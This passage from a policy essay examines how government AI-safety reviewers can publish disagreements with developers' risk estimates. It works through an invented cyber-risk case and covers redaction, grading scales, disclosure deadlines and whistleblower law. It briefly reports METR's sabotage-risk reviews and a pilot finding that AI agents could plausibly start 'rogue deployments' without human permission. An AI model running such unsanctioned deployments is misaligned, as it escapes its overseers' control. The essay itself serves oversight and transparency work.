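Several private bodies have tried to write this distinction into their rules. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for independent audits of AI companies, would let a company correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions at fixed points. Auditors would record the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final audit record. If the two sides still disagreed, they could go to arbitration, as long as it did not significantly delay the audit.

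SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, follows a standard called AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so that they can identify confidential business information, but they cannot redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings.

A developer might claim that every unfavourable finding is confidential, so the reviewer needs to decide each confidentiality claim itself and accept only a few kinds of objection. In the invented case, the reviewer could give the developer ten working days to identify errors, business secrets and security risks. The developer could then have the filter detail and the customer's name removed, and insist on a proper description of the test. It could also have its reply printed beside the 8 percent estimate. The reviewer would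 answer each rejected objection in writing, which would help the reviewer if the developer went to court.

Consultation can still become a veto if it lasts too long. When the European Commission sends a developer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, it must allow at least 21 days for written observations of up to 50 pages. That wait is reasonable before a large fine, but in the invented case it would use up most of the month left before the release. METR published its research-automation review about nine weeks after the review officially started. A reviewer in a hurry could publish its one-sentence disagreement first and the explanation later.

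Fact-checking can also remove disagreements from a review for good reasons. An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in response. Someone who read only the final list would underestimate how much the two sides had disagreed, so METR included both sets of numbers in a footnote, without revealing any secrets.

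### Grading the disagreement

A fixed scale, published in advance, makes it harder for a reviewer to soften its wording from one model to the next. METR grades the evidence and the reasoning behind each major claim as "sufficient" or as having "significant" or "critical" issues, and records separately whether it agrees with the claim. A critical issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. On such a scale, the invented developer's argument would have critical issues.

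The separate grades are useful because a reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still find the argument poor. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also found several supporting claims weak unless backed by further analysis. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A government reviewer working before release has no such record, so the same evidence might justify a lower grade.

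A reviewer using a grading scale can still choose the milder of two grades to keep a developer happy. METR gave no critical grades in its 2025 sabotage review or its review of the research-automation argument, so these reviews don't show how a developer would react to one.

Grades can also look more precise than they are. A developer could fairly object that the reviewer's 8 percent is a guess, although so is its own 1 percent. Ranges would help, because if the reviewer published "4 to 15 percent" and the developer "0.5 to 2 percent", readers could see that the ranges did not overlap. The reviewer should also define its words, for example by using "low" only for risks below 2 percent a year.

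Government testers have discussed standard templates for evaluators' reports. In its summary of the discussion, the AI Security Institute wrote that templates could be useful but would have to suit a wide range of evaluations. A grade for the developer's overall conclusion could be standard even if the rest of the report varied.

### Removing secrets and testing secrecy claims

A non-confidential version replaces each protected passage with a summary. The reviewer could describe the filter detail as "a weakness in one safeguard" and Northmere Water as "an operator of essential services". For its 52 percent result, it could state what kind of network the model attacked and whether the filter was on, without publishing the tasks.

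The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test, which risks it covers and which contexts the results apply to. The AI Security Institute calls the paper a case for maximum transparency, except for material such as hazardous test data and methods of bypassing safeguards.

A summary can reveal confidential information when readers combine its details with each other or with public information. If the reviewer publishes its score of 52 percent and adds that this was 21 points above the developer's, anyone can work out that the developer's score was 31 percent. Readers can also identify an unnamed operator of essential services if it is the only one that has advertised a job involving the new model. The reviewer therefore has to check the finished text as a whole, even if every sentence looks safe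 on its own.

Heavy redaction causes the opposite problem, because readers cannot tell whether the missing passages matter. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment on its redactions, including whether they affected METR's disagreements. It also asked whether its public reasons were convincing and whether it had reasonably balanced its own interests against transparency. METR recommended summarising some of the redacted information about how Anthropic's models differed, and the final report included more detail.

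A reviewer could answer the last of those questions in every report. In the invented case, it would write, "The withheld test results are important to our conclusion." Readers would still have to trust the reviewer's judgement of what is important. In its four-company pilot, METR explicitly noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting detail was redacted without a specific note.

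A reviewer can discourage excessive secrecy claims by letting them lapse unless the developer justifies them by a deadline. The Commission already has this power in proceedings that may lead to a fine. AISI and CAISI could ask for a similar term in their access agreements. A developer that had marked the whole memo "confidential" would then have to explain why the sentence about criminal groups was secret.

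Making confidentiality claims lapse unless they are defended by a deadline works against careless companies but not determined ones, because a large company can pay lawyers to defend every line. If a lawyer missed the deadline, publishing the filter detail would also put customers at risk for a mistake they didn't make. Claims about security or other people's information should therefore not lapse.

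### Waiting for the release or the repair

Once the model is on sale, the reviewer can buy access like any other customer and repeat its tests. The developer has less reason to call the new score confidential, because it comes from a product that outsiders can examine. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts similarly exempts academic publications from confidentiality if they are based on the public version of a model, but does not exempt results from unreleased versions.

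But the repeated test may measure something different. Suppose the public model, with its filter on, completes 20 percent of the attack tasks. Publishing that number would make the disagreement look smaller, although an attacker who got past the filter would still have a model that can complete 52 percent of the tasks. The test also comes too late to support a call to delay the release.

Developers sometimes suspend the accounts of users who appear to be planning attacks, which can stop honest testers too. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) offers legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions, as long as they disclose their findings responsibly. These proposals mainly concern private researchers, but a government reviewer would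 benefit if others could repeat its tests and confirm the result.

The reviewer should withhold the filter detail until the developer repairs the filter, even if the release comes first. OpenAI's excerpts include a clause that ends confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. Two years is too long for a customer choosing between current models, and the developer might claim indefinitely that the filter's design is a trade secret. A better rule would let the reviewer publish once the filter is repaired, or on a fixed date if the developer never repairs it.

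If the deadline passes and the developer has not repaired a serious weakness, the reviewer could announce that fact without describing the weakness. Publishing the details would help attackers, and extending the deadline would reward the developer for doing nothing. Attackers would still learn from the announcement that a weakness exists, so the reviewer should make it only if customers could use the warning, for example by restricting what the model can reach on their networks.

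Other developers' systems may have the same flaw. Stanford CRFM recommends a central organisation to coordinate reports of flaws among everyone affected. Without one, a reviewer that publishes as soon as the first developer has fixed the flaw could expose the customers of another developer that hasn't.

### Aggregated reports and private briefings

A reviewer may be able to publish some disagreements only as part of a total. It could write, "Of the six assessments we examined this year, two understated cyber risk by at least a factor of five." A legislator would learn that the problem was not confined to one company, and the 1 percent figure would stay confidential. But Northmere Water still wouldn't know whether to worry about its own model, and if the group is small, outsiders may be able to work out which companies are meant.

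Aggregated findings can be useful without a company's name attached, as METR's four-company pilot shows. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. But METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, which a customer choosing a supplier needs.

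A reviewer can disclose much more in a private briefing to a parliamentary or congressional committee. If the law and any access agreement allowed it, legislators could see all eight sentences, compare 1 percent with 8 percent, and ask why nobody had delayed the release.

Legislators who learn a secret this way usually cannot repeat it, and few have staff who can judge a dispute over test scores. A committee could still publish one sentence, such as "We have seen the withheld evidence and consider the reviewer's concern serious."

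*Frontier AI Auditing* combines several of these methods by giving different readers different versions. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full audit report. Other relevant government bodies could see a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions. The company could write a summary itself if the auditor attested that it was fair. The auditor could refuse to attest to a summary that left out bad news, but the refusal would help readers only if they knew that an audit had taken place.

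### Can staff release the memo themselves?

If the reviewer's managers shelve the memo, whistleblower law in all three systems gives little help to the scientist who wrote it if they were only overruled on a question of risk.

Article 22a of the EU Staff Regulations requires EU officials to report suspected illegal activity, or serious breaches of officials' duties, to their superiors or to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. If they have done so and allowed time for action, Article 22b also protects reports to the European Ombudsman and to the presidents of the Commission, the Council, the Parliament and the Court of Auditors, but not reports to journalists. These articles may not cover a disagreement about risk, because a developer that honestly estimated the risk at 1 percent has not necessarily broken the AI Act, nor has a manager who shelves a memo necessarily broken a duty.

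The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, protects some disclosures to the press. But the Staff Regulations still govern what EU officials report about their own institutions. Outside experts who test a model for the Commission may be able to rely on the directive if they discover a breach.

Officials can also ask to publish under their own names. Article 17a gives the Commission 30 working days to object that publication would seriously damage the EU's interests. If it does not object, the official may publish, but still may not disclose non-public information from the job. The scientist could perhaps write an article on why risk assessments should consider criminal groups, without mentioning the developer.

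In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers' disclosures about crimes, breaches of legal obligations and dangers to health or safety, among other things. A confidentiality clause cannot override this protection. Telling a newspaper is harder to justify than telling a manager. The worker must normally have raised the matter internally first or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances.

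The 8 percent estimate could be a problem for a British scientist. The Act covers harm that is "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna* (2004), the Employment Appeal Tribunal read that word to mean more probable than not. The scientist would have to argue that an 8 percent chance of serious harm already puts people in danger.

American law fits this situation more closely. Since 2012 it has protected federal employees who disclose the censorship of research or technical information if they reasonably believe that the censorship causes, for example, lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. A CAISI scientist could take a suppressed test result to an inspector general on that basis. But the law generally does not protect complaints about lawful policy decisions, and managers would probably say that withholding the result was a lawful policy decision.

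Going to the press is riskier because of the exception for disclosures that a statute specifically prohibits. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some flights. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the exception does not cover disclosures prohibited only by an agency's own regulation. The Trade Secrets Act is a statute, so a scientist who leaked the developer's 31 percent score would have a weaker case than MacLean. The scientist could argue that the Act is too broad to be a specific prohibition, but would risk losing their job, and possibly being prosecuted, if that argument failed.

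Whistleblower law protects the person who speaks, often after long litigation. MacLean lost his job in 2006 and won in the Supreme Court almost nine years later. The law does not oblige anyone to publish the 8 percent estimate, and an inspector general may investigate the complaint without telling the public what the memo contained. A leak reaches the public faster, but a scientist acting alone has nobody to check whether the document would expose a customer or help an attacker.

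A publication rule would also cover ordinary disagreements that no sensible official would risk a career to disclose. The EMA already publishes its experts' dissents, with reasons, after removing confidential information. Under a similar rule, the reviewer could publish the scientist's 8 percent beside its official view, so nobody would have to leak it.
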